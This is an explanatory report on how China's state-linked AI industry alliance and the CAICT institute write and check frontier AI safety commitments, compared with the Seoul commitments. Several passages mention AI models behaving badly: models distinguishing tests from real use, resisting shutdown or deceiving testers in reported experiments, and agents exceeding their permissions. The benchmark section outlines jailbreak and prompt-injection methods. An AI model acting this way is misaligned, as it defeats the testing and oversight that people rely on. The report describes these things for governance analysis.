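# State-linked industry associations, standards bodies and auditors in frontier AI safety

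## Who writes, checks and enforces AI safety promises

Developers of the most capable AI models have publicly promised to test those models for severe dangers, keep the dangers within limits and publish how they do so. These promises are called safety commitments, and a company that signs a set of them is a signatory. Safety commitments are not legally binding by themselves. How reliable they are depends on who wrote them, who tests the models, who judges whether a company kept its commitments and who can act if it did not.

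In China, an industry alliance run from a ministry's research institute wrote the main set of AI safety commitments, and the same institute tests models. Elsewhere, formal standards bodies, private auditors, government testing institutes and regulators divide the work of writing, checking and enforcing commitments.

### Frontier models and severe risks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. The set of frontier models changes from year to year, and people disagree about how close to the limit a model must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, includes any model no more than a year behind the best. The companies that made the best-known promises, at Seoul in 2024, used a narrower definition, models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced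 models". A developer six months behind the leaders meets the first definition but arguably not the second, so the difference matters in any country whose companies follow the frontier more often than they set it.

The promises cover a narrow range of harms. METR, a research non-profit, compared twelve companies' safety documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three dangers that appear most often are a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, one that automates cyberattacks, and one that does AI research at the level of a human expert and so speeds up everything else. Some companies also include models that copy themselves across servers, manipulate people on a large scale or deceive their developers.

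One measure of "severe" harm comes from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, in which Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) set the minimum for an AI catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. Most familiar complaints about AI involve far less harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, note that these documents put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. They also give a reason to take the narrow focus on severe harms seriously. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

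### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them, along with one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai. The news service MLex (2025) reported that four more joined in February 2025, just before the follow-up summit in Paris: the chipmaker Nvidia, the start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. This brought the total to twenty signatories, three of them Chinese.

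The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four contain the core of the promise. Each company undertakes to:

1. assess the risks of a model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training, taking into account what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work;
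2. set thresholds, meaning levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models come;
3. describe how it will keep risk within the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or by protecting its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to obtain the model;
4. lay down in advance what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and carry on only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below.

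The fourth paragraph also contains the document's strongest wording. "In the extreme", the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold. The remaining paragraphs cover investing in better methods, assigning internal responsibility and resources, being transparent with the public, and explaining what part outsiders play. Each company also had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, stating which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how. METR had counted twelve such frameworks by December 2025.

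OpenAI's framework, for instance, sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards for such a model even during development. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of promise an "if-then commitment", in which the company specifies beforehand what measures it will take if a test finds a given capability.

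The company makes almost every decision in this sequence. It sets its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors" that may include its home government "as appropriate", and assesses the remaining risk itself. It may withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Under the last paragraph, it must explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing its models, its framework and its adherence, so a company that involves no outsiders can satisfy the duty by saying so. The text contains no penalties. In the UK government's announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments and said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

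The signatories did accept one principle that helps outsiders: it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. A published framework gives critics something definite to compare with a company's conduct. Before the Seoul summit, only a few developers had published one.

### Four jobs

A safety rule needs people to write it, test the product, judge whether the maker followed the rule, and impose a consequence if the maker did not. One body can do several of these jobs, and the body people expect to do them may do none.

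Electrical equipment in American workplaces is a familiar case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates it, and OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* expl
 who does what. Standards organisations publish the test standards, and OSHA decides which ones are appropriate but does not write them. Private laboratories test equipment against the standards and certify what passes, and the manufacturer puts the laboratory's mark on the product. OSHA's inspectors look for the mark during workplace visits, and OSHA can penalise an employer whose equipment lacks a required approval.

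The laboratory in this arrangement both tests and judges, so fewer than four bodies can do the four jobs. OSHA decides which laboratories qualify, audits them regularly and makes them apply for renewal every five years. It has authority only over employers, so the pressure on manufacturers is indirect. They seek certification because their customers need it.

The Seoul arrangement divides these jobs quite differently. Governments and companies agreed on a general text, but the rule that matters in practice is the framework each company writes for itself. The company also tests its own model, with outside help if it wants it, and judges whether it has kept to the framework. Nobody has the fourth job, enforcement. Some legislators have since begun to change that. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it,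 as Zhang and colleagues describe, though the developer still decides most of what goes into it.

The comparison with electrical goods has limits. A laboratory that certifies an appliance can expect later units to behave like the one it tested. AI developers keep altering their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testing can miss a dangerous capability. Dividing up the jobs of writing, checking and enforcing promises therefore does less for AI than it has done for electrical equipment unless the tests are sound.

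### Kinds of checking

Engineers and trade officials already have terms for who checks a product. The international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines three, based on the checker's relation to the product.

In first-party checking, the organisation that makes or provides the product checks it. An outside consultant who works on the organisation's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party. In second-party checking, the checker has an interest in the product as a user, like a bank that examines a model before buying access to it. The standard's examples also include consumer groups and regulators that protect consumers. In third-party checking, the checker is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

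Two types of body that matter for frontier AI don't fit neatly into these categories. A government testing institute is independent of the developer, but governments also buy AI and act on behalf of its users, so the institute falls somewhere between the second and third categories. An industry association is even harder to classify because it depends on who controls it. If the member companies do, its checks on them are close to first-party checks, while if a ministry does, the checks may be independent of the companies but not of the state. ISO/IEC expressly allow a trade association or a governmental authority to own a checking scheme, so the type of body alone is not enough to classify its checks.

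Checkers also differ in what they look for. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which people often conflate. A compliance review checks whether a developer did what its own framework or commitment requires, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework would keep risk low enough if the developer followed it.

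Suppose a company promises to test every model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards if a model helps a novice. A compliance reviewer checks whether the company ran the tests on time and added any safeguards they called for. An adequacy reviewer judges whether the tests would catch the danger and whether the safeguards would stop a determined user. The company can pass either review and fail the other. Weak promises are easier to keep, so relying only on compliance reviews gives companies a reason to promise little.

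Both reviews need more information than companies normally publish. A disclosure is a developer's own published account of its safety practice, and readers cannot tell from the account alone whether it is accurate. Homewood and colleagues point out that even a company's directors and staff on other projects may not know whether colleagues follow the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, also found commitments so vague that it was hard to determine whether planned responses were adequate or whether companies had met them.

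### Independence and capture

ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. Calling a body independent therefore tells readers little unless they know whom it is independent from. For frontier AI, the relevant parties are the company whose model is under review, the industry as a whole, and the state.

A private audit firm may be independent of any government but still rely on the developer for its fee. A government testing institute is independent of the developer, but ministers set its budget and remit. An association may be too large for any single company to control but still depend on its members collectively and on a ministry.

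A body can be free from a company's control and still have a commercial tie to it. Laboratories that certify electrical equipment must be completely independent of manufacturers, yet manufacturers ask them for quotes. For this reason, ISO/IEC treat impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome of a check, as a separate quality. Brundage and colleagues want auditors free from "commercial or political influence". They propose compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

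Capture occurs when a rule-writer or checker favors the interests of those it oversees or depends on, whether or not anyone orders it to. An auditor may soften a finding for fear of losing the client, and officials may do the same because their superiors want the national industry to look good. Since neither is likely to admit this, the evidence is usually indirect: who pays and appoints the checker, who can stop publication, and whether the checker has ever published a finding that embarrassed the people it depends on.

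### The bodies and the dispute

Five kinds of body do some or all of the four jobs for frontier AI.

- A state-linked association is an industry membership body that a government ministry or its institute founded, staffs or directs. The main example is the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), under whose auspices seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024.
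- A standards body writes technical standards by a formal procedure of committees, comment and consensus. ISO and IEC do this internationally. In China the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, also writes standards for AI safety.
- A third-party auditor is a reviewer outside both the developer and its trade association who checks the developer's claims. Such auditors may be commercial firms or non-profits.
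- A government testing institute is a public body that evaluates AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute.
- A regulator applies binding rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator, requires providers of generative AI services that could sway public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release.

In China, these roles overlap. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), runs the AIIA's secretariat and also tests models. The dispute is whether a body that represents an industry and reports to a ministry can credibly write and check that industry's safety promises.

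Much depends on what the ministry wants. If it wants companies to keep their promises even if that slows growth somewhat, its control over the association could offset the members' influence and could get the checkers access that a private auditor would have to negotiate. If it mainly wants the industry to grow, its interests align with the members', and neither has much reason to publish bad news. For critics to tell which is the case, the association or its parent institute would have to release enough information about individual companies for somebody else to check.

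## How China's AI industry alliance wrote its safety commitments

The AIIA began as part of China's industrial policy. In 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national plan for developing AI, and on 13 October officials launched the alliance to help carry it out. At the inauguration, Lin Nianxiu, a deputy director of the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said that companies and institutes urgently needed to unite to "optimize the whole industry chain" (Cheng, 2017, *China calls for AI alliance*).

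Two accounts differ on who led the alliance's founding, though neither puts a company in charge. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) names four state bodies as leaders of the founding group: the planning agency, the science ministry, MIIT and the CAC. New America's *Translation* (2019), which relies on the alliance's own website, says CAICT led the founding institutions. Both may be right, since ministries can lend their authority to a project that an institute organises.

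### From the ministry to the members

The AIIA, which is linked to MIIT through CAICT, recruits member companies and invites them to sign its texts. Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA.

Other people also hold posts in more than one of these bodies. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, reported on the alliance's plenary meeting in February 2026. Wang Jiangping, a former vice minister of MIIT, chairs the strategic committee that the AIIA set up in 2025. Wei Kai of CAICT heads the alliance's General Group and presented its annual report. Wei is also secretary-general of MIIT's committee for AI standards, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026).

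Speeches at the February meeting offer some evidence of what the ministry wants from the alliance. Gan Xiaobin, an MIIT official, listed four priorities, mentioning industry self-regulation under the last, and called on the alliance to do more to make Chinese industry globally competitive. Yu listed five tasks for 2026, in this order: a national testing platform to encourage innovation; wider industrial use; closer ties between chipmakers, model developers and investors; help for companies expanding abroad; and self-discipline. The order of items in a speech is weak evidence of priorities, but four of Yu's five tasks are about growth.

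Luong and Arnold examined the alliance's membership list as of March 2020 and found that 511 of the 567 named members were companies. But the state's share was much larger in the senior tiers. State-owned firms and government bodies made up 9 percent of ordinary members, 19 percent of board members and nearly half of the vice-chairs, the highest tier. Luong and Arnold think it reasonable to assume that the alliance follows the central government's priorities, perhaps more than the industry's where the two differ.

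They infer this mostly from who holds the seats, but they also cite the AIIA's argument that authoritative third-party platforms such as itself, rather than private companies, should lead the writing of standards for AI chips. By February 2026 the AIIA had grown to 1,439 members, including 337 that joined in 2025, so the balance may have changed.

Membership can also bring money. The start-up iDeepWise won the alliance's medical AI competition in 2018 and received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan of research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund. Luong and Arnold note that such sums could be decisive for a young company, though they would matter far less to Alibaba or Tencent.

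### The pledge of 2019

Before it wrote its safety commitments, the alliance published a draft Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline on 31 May 2019 and invited comments from members and the public until 30 June. New America translated all eighteen articles, most of which state general ethical principles such as fairness, privacy and respect for human dignity.

A few of the pledge's articles are closer than the rest to the later safety commitments. Article 5 covers evaluating a system's risks and ensuring that people can promptly take it over, to avoid harm from a loss of control. Article 10 covers gradually building "industry supervision mechanisms", and Article 11 covers turning ethical principles into measurable standards. Under Article 18, the AIIA alone writes, revises and interprets the pledge. Signatories accept "society's supervision", but no article names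 anyone to check compliance or specifies a penalty.

The pledge may have had more influence than its wording suggests. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) traces Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to work by the AIIA in 2019 and 2020. Working groups led by CAICT officials produced the pledge and a set of recommendations, and regulators later built on both. The draft pledge mentions neither recommendation algorithms nor deepfakes, so the working groups' recommendations probably influenced the regulations more than the pledge did. Still, a company that signs an AIIA text has some reason to expect that parts of it will become law.

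### The six commitments of December 2024

CAICT (2026), in *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a research report on AI safety governance, confirms that the institute drafted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments through the AIIA and released them in December 2024. The English text from the China AI Industry Alliance (2024) presents them as "industry self-regulation" that will support "high-quality development". Signatories promise six things:

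1. **Organisation.** The company names a leader responsible for AI safety and sets up specialist teams. It defines "realistic safety risk baselines" and manages risk throughout a model's development and deployment. It also takes "appropriate" safety measures in open-source projects, where it lets others download and modify its models.
2. **Testing.** Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, test it before each release or update. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
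3. **Data.** The company looks for data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupt examples in the training data. It encrypts operational data and restricts access to business secrets and to what users upload.
4. **Infrastructure.** It monitors the hardware and software that its AI systems run on, stages regular simulated break-ins, and prepares a plan for incidents that assigns responsibility.
5. **Transparency.** It discloses its safety measures and explains what a model can do, where people can use it and what its limits are. It tells the public about potential risks, for example in model documentation or service agreements.
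6. **Research.** It studies risks in new applications such as robots and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves. These risks include bias and "uncontrollable elements". It shares its findings with the public.

The third and fourth commitments are mostly ordinary information security, which a bank or cloud provider would also practise. None of the six mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI or the automation of AI research, the three dangers that appear most often in Western developers' frameworks. A company could satisfy much of the second commitment by checking that its model gives reliable medical and legal answers. It could also test for dangerous capabilities under that commitment, but it has not specifically promised to.

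The first 17 signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, state-owned China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. They also included Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments. By January 2026 CAICT counted 22 signatories to the alliance's commitments and reported that 18 companies had disclosed how they were carrying them out.

### How they compare with Seoul

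Singer finds strong similarities between the two texts, including some identical phrases, and concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese commitments directly. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) also says the commitments closely mirror the Seoul text. That is true of the promises on testing, internal responsibility and transparency, but not of the second and fourth Seoul paragraphs, which cover when a company should stop.

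| Seoul paragraph | Nearest Chinese commitment | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | 1 and 2: manage risk throughout the life cycle and red-team before release | The Chinese text expressly covers updates but does not mention outside evaluators |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor them | 1: define "realistic" safety baselines | Chinese signatories need not explain their baselines or check whether a model has crossed them |
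| III. Keep risk within the thresholds | 1, 3 and 4: outline mitigations and protect data and infrastructure | The Chinese text has more on data but sets no level that risk must stay below |
| IV. Develop and deploy further only if remaining risk stays below the thresholds | None | Chinese signatories make no promise to hold back a model |
| V. Invest in better methods | 6: research frontier risks | Seoul links this work to the thresholds, while the Chinese research covers wider topics, including bias |
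| VI. Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | 1: name a leader and form specialist teams | The Chinese text is more specific about who is responsible |
| VII. Report publicly on implementation and share more with governments | 5: disclose safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks | Seoul allows companies to withhold some information, while the Chinese text has no stated exception and no duty to share more with governments |
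| VIII. Explain what part outsiders play, if any | None | The Chinese preamble only accepts "the oversight of all stakeholders" |

The phrase "safety risk baselines" is the closest the Chinese text comes to a threshold, meaning a level of danger that triggers a decision. But a baseline is usually a minimum standard that every product should meet. The commitments let each company decide whether to use its baselines as thresholds, and they attach no consequence to a breach.

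Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen, despite its safeguards. A Seoul signatory has promised not to release the model if the risk is above its threshold. A company that signed only the Chinese text has promised to test the model, follow a process for mitigating risks and warn the public. It could do all this, release the model anyway and argue that it had kept its commitments, although Chinese law might still prevent the release.

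The difference is smaller in practice than on paper, because Seoul signatories choose their own thresholds. But the Chinese commitments do not require companies to publish a safety framework, as the Seoul commitments do, so outsiders have no fixed document from each company to examine.

The Chinese text goes further than the Seoul text in some areas. Singer points to its fuller requirements on data and infrastructure and to its provision on open-source releases, where Chinese developers are especially competitive. AGORA's copy of the Seoul text contains no promise specifically about open-source models. Open-source releases matter because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But the Chinese signatories promise only "appropriate" measures and decide for themselves what is appropriate.

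Singer suggests that the commitments lack thresholds because firm limits could look too restrictive at a time when the Chinese government wants AI to boost growth and is trying to reassure companies after its earlier crackdown on the technology sector. This is plausible, though Singer cites no statement by the drafters. Ignorance of thresholds is a less likely explanation, at least for CAICT's more recent work. Its January 2026 report advises developers to set criteria for how much frontier risk they will accept, and gives OpenAI's framework as an example. The report also describes experiments in which models resisted shutdown or deceived their testers. Yet it summarizes the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release, which omits their most demanding part.

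### The framework of July 2025

The next version of the commitments came out under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Its founders launched it in February 2025, alongside the Paris summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. Its Chinese name uses the word for "network", which is more accurate than "association".

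CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and also advises the government. Several of its members test models, but Singer and colleagues found little sign that the network itself would test them. As of 2025, according to AI Frontiers, it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. An official of the state planning agency had publicly confirmed that the government backed the network, but the network's exact relationship with the government was unclear.

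On 26 July 2025, CnAISDA hosted a session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Yu Xiaohui and representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai laboratory and another MIIT institute released the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework. The bilingual text, CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), names CAICT as the body that led the work. CAICT therefore wrote both versions of the commitments, first through an industry alliance and then through a network with a more international role.

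The first five commitments are nearly the same as in 2024. The first is a little clearer in Chinese, which describes the baselines as suiting actual needs where the English says "realistic". That wording gives a company even more room to choose its own baselines. A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation, public education and training in AI skills.

The sixth commitment changed most. Companies now promise to assess how people might misuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent misuse "in high-risk scenarios". This brings the text closer to the concerns raised in Seoul, but the framework defines neither phrase and does not mention weapons. Speakers at the same session were more direct; according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

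The drafters also dropped companies' 2024 promise to assess "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. The new version still has no promise to withhold a dangerous model. AI Frontiers reports that CnAISDA's founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The network therefore supports thresholds in international discussions, although the framework still sets none for companies.

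### Did DeepSeek refuse to sign?

AI Frontiers treats the July framework as a second round of commitments and describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from it. DeepSeek had signed the original commitments in 2024, so its absence could mean that it was unwilling to go further. The opposing view is that companies had not yet signed the framework because it was a plan for work the alliance still had to do. On this view, DeepSeek had shown no reluctance, since it had just joined other companies in disclosing how it carried out the original commitments.

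The published framework has no list of company signatories, so DeepSeek's name is missing along with those of Alibaba, Huawei and every other developer. CnAISDA's members launched the framework, and its presenters came from research institutions. CAICT's January 2026 report gives the number of signatories for the 2024 commitments but not for the framework.

The framework is written as a set of promises, most of which repeat what companies had already signed, and its preamble calls them "our code of conduct". "Work plan" is therefore not quite the right label either. CAICT added to the confusion in its announcement by promising to work with "signatory companies" (签署企业) to put the framework into practice, without specifying which text those companies had signed.

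The absence of DeepSeek's name is therefore not evidence that it refused. DeepSeek may have declined a private approach from the organisers, but neither side of the dispute has shown that this happened. There is also no evidence that DeepSeek accepted the new promise on misuse, since its 2024 signature covers only the earlier text.

### The convention on AI agents

CAICT also helped to write another set of commitments, for AI agents. Twenty founding organisations released the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development on 4 November 2026 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) describes CAICT as the group's leader. Phoenix's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026), which draws on CAICT's own notice, adds that the China Federation of Internet Societies organised the drafting. Neither account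 mentions the AIIA.

The state has an explicit role in this project, as the convention carries out an instruction to strengthen industry self-discipline from an official policy document on agents. The eighteen founders Phoenix names include Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Baidu, phone makers such as Xiaomi and OPPO, and several security companies, but no specialised model developer such as DeepSeek or Zhipu.

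Only some of the convention's eight measures concern safety. The others include common infrastructure, compatibility between different companies' agents, wider industrial use and open access to the technology. CAICT is thus writing safety commitments for a market that it is also helping to create. Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, said in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (Cui, 2026) that connections between agents from different companies were still in technical trials. Ao wanted trusted organisations to provide shared services such as identity management, and to look for ways of running them commercially.

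The safety measure is more concrete about agents than either earlier text. Cui reports that companies will develop ways to assess risks in advance, monitor agents while they run, control their behaviour and cut them off when something goes wrong. They will also "strive" to ensure that models and plug-ins come from reliable sources, share information about risks and respond to them jointly. The dangers listed are agents that exceed their permissions, leaks of private data and even loss of control, a concern the 2025 framework had dropped. Another measure protects users' right to keep final control, according to China.com's *《智能体发展自律公约》发布 促进行业规范与发展* (2026).

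An emergency cut-off resembles the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model, but it stops an agent that is already misbehaving, while the Seoul promise applies before anyone can use the model. A cut-off may be enough for an agent that makes unauthorised payments. It would do little about a model that gives someone instructions for a weapon, because the person keeps the instructions after the system stops.

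The founders promise to review the convention periodically and to accept supervision by the public and by "industry organisations". The federation that organised the drafting is an industry organisation, so it could also become one of the supervisors.

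## How the alliance and its parent institute check companies

To find out what companies do about AI safety, CAICT and the AIIA collect the companies' own accounts of how they carry out the 2024 commitments and run a benchmark, a fixed set of questions and tasks for comparing models. Only the companies vouch for their accounts. The benchmark results do not depend on a company's word, but CAICT rarely says which model got which score.

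### The disclosures of July 2025

CAICT began collecting examples of safety practice in March 2025. That July, it and the AIIA launched a website to display them, as Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) describes. The site also showed five new signatories to the 2024 commitments, bringing the total to 22. The five are the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, none of which mainly develops frontier models.

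The site presents 43 practices from 18 companies. According to CAICT's January 2026 report, their subjects include how companies organise their safety teams, manage risk, set their safety baselines, red-team their models and respond to incidents. Together, the practices touch on all six commitments, but the companies averaged fewer than two and a half practices each. Unless single practices dealt with several commitments, the average company gave examples for fewer than half of the six. At least four of the 22 signatories gave no examples.

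The entries are brief summaries. Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing that works on AI safety, found them "relatively generic" and learned little from them about any individual company. CAICT's report gives an idea of what companies count as a safety practice, although it does not present these examples as entries from the site:

- China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on the risks of running AI infrastructure, providing AI services and using them.
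- Alibaba has drawn up compliance points on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property, which it applies throughout a product's life.
- Tencent has built a tool that looks for security flaws in 30 kinds of AI software component.

The Tencent example is the easiest to check, because a scanner either finds the flaws or misses them. The other two examples show that a company has written rules, but an outsider cannot tell whether anyone follows them.

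A disclosure is useful to outsiders if it is specific enough that someone could disprove it. A company that says only that it red-teams its models has said almost nothing that anyone could disprove. A former employee or a rival researcher could contradict a company that named the model, said who attacked it and for how long, and described what they found and what the company fixed before release. CAICT seems to have also wanted to help companies learn from each other. It complains in its report that companies facing a new risk struggle to learn from others' experience, and a collection of typical practices could help even if it is too general to hold anyone to account.

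### Plans to verify the disclosures

CAICT has recognized from the start that someone should check these accounts. When it announced the revised commitments framework in July 2025, it promised to put the framework into practice through disclosure and "test verification" (测试验证). In January 2026, it was still describing verification as a future step. It suggested that industry could test companies' practices through self-discipline commitments, trials in controlled environments and cooperation with third parties. One benefit would be to ensure that companies' disclosures are true and their measures work.

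The same passage includes a model for this, a pilot by Singapore's AI Verify Foundation in which companies from several countries had their AI systems tested and reviewed within a common framework. The foundation then published a report on the problems the companies shared. CAICT is also leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risk, which would set requirements for a company's organisation, procedures and controls. Reviewers could use it as a checklist, although it would cover how a company is run more than how dangerous its models are.

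CAICT does not appear to have published any check of the disclosures since then. So far it has only collected and displayed them, so they remain the companies' own claims.

### What the benchmark contains

The AI Safety Benchmark is a more substantial project. CAICT set it up through the AIIA with more than 30 organisations and released the first results in April 2024. It has since grown to over a million test items and more than 20 methods of attack, which are ways of getting a model to do something it would normally refuse. The simplest is to put a harmful request inside a story or give a false pretext for it. Another is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Testers can compare a model's response to a plain request with its response to the same request in disguise.

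The benchmark originally had three dimensions, which CAICT divides into more than 30 types of risk:

1. "bottom lines and red lines"
2. data security
3. social ethics

CAICT says the benchmark helps developers keep to the bottom lines and red lines of compliance. In this sense, a model can cross a red line by producing content that Chinese rules forbid. In Western debates about AI, by contrast, a red line is usually a limit that a system must never cross because the result could be catastrophic.

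The first round did include some topics closer to the Western meaning. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* mentions two, "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". ChinAI is a newsletter in which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI. The two topics seem to concern whether a model says it wants power or expresses hostility towards people. A model's statements about its wishes are weak evidence of how it would act, but such questions were at least an early attempt to test for loss of control.

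Version 2.0, released in 2025, has five dimensions: content, protection, application, scenarios and the frontier. The frontier dimension makes advanced risks a formal part of the framework, but the results that have drawn attention so far mostly concern false statements, resistance to attacks and computer code.

CAICT has kept the project going, which not all benchmark developers do. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Ding revisited three Chinese safety benchmarks in mid-2025. SuperCLUE-Safety had last added models in January 2024, and Flames had not been updated since December 2023, but CAICT was publishing new results every quarter. Ding later said one reason is that the AIIA helps CAICT get companies to take part.

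The quarterly rounds vary widely in scope. In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tried various attacks on seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. In the first quarter of 2025, it reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things as fact. Ding inferred from this that the benchmark was shrinking, but corrected that judgement in 2026 after finding CAICT's tests of coding models.

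In CAICT's hallucination tests, all fifteen language models gave false output more than 10 percent of the time. For multimodal models the rate was above 30 percent. These figures matter for a model that gives medical or legal answers, but they have little to do with whether it could help someone build a weapon.

### Registration and certificates

Companies can also apply to have their products tested. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes the procedure for the first batch of 2026. A company registers, and CAICT tests the product in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results.

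The tests fall into five categories, which do not match the five dimensions of version 2.0. Ding gives an example from each:

- **Internal safety:** the safety of models that write code
- **Platforms:** the trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models
- **Applications:** the safety of AI smartphones
- **AI used for security:** automated safety tests with agents
- **Infrastructure:** how much of a coding task an AI system does autonomously

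The last of these could matter for severe risks, since a system that writes software with little human help could also speed up AI research. But a certificate for a smartphone or a development platform doesn't show whether a frontier model is dangerous, so the significance of a company's CAICT certificate depends on what it covers.

Because registration is voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can stay away or enter a safer product. If CAICT names only the companies that pass, readers cannot tell whether a missing company failed or never applied. CAICT could fix this by publishing every entrant's name and score. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published the results of the summer's tests.

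### The test of fifteen coding models

CAICT's strongest evidence about particular companies' models comes from a July 2025 test of 15 open-source models that write or analyse computer code. Nine belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family, four to Zhipu's GLM family and two to DeepSeek. CAICT published the full results that November in a 58-page report, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises. CAICT warned that coding models could enable large-scale cyberattacks without human operators.

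CAICT's test set for such models has more than 15,000 items. To make them, the testers took pieces of code from open-source projects, generated risky samples from the code and used prompt attacks to turn the samples into malicious instructions. The set covers nine programming languages, 14 kinds of coding task and 13 methods of attack.

The evaluation looked at malfunctions, such as faulty code, as well as misuse, such as writing malware. It covered three types of task:

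| Type of task | What the model does | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Text to code | Writes a program from a description in words | Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts; 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without any changes; models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced prompt attacks |
| Code to code | Rewrites or extends existing code | Models resisted malicious rewriting tasks 53.7 percent of the time |
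| Code to text | Explains what code does | Models made errors, but CAICT judged the potential for misuse to be lower |

CAICT rated the risk of one model as "controllable", three as low, nine as medium and two as high, and rated the group as medium overall. These results are unflattering to three of China's best-known developers, and their publication suggests that the state institute was not only trying to promote the national industry.

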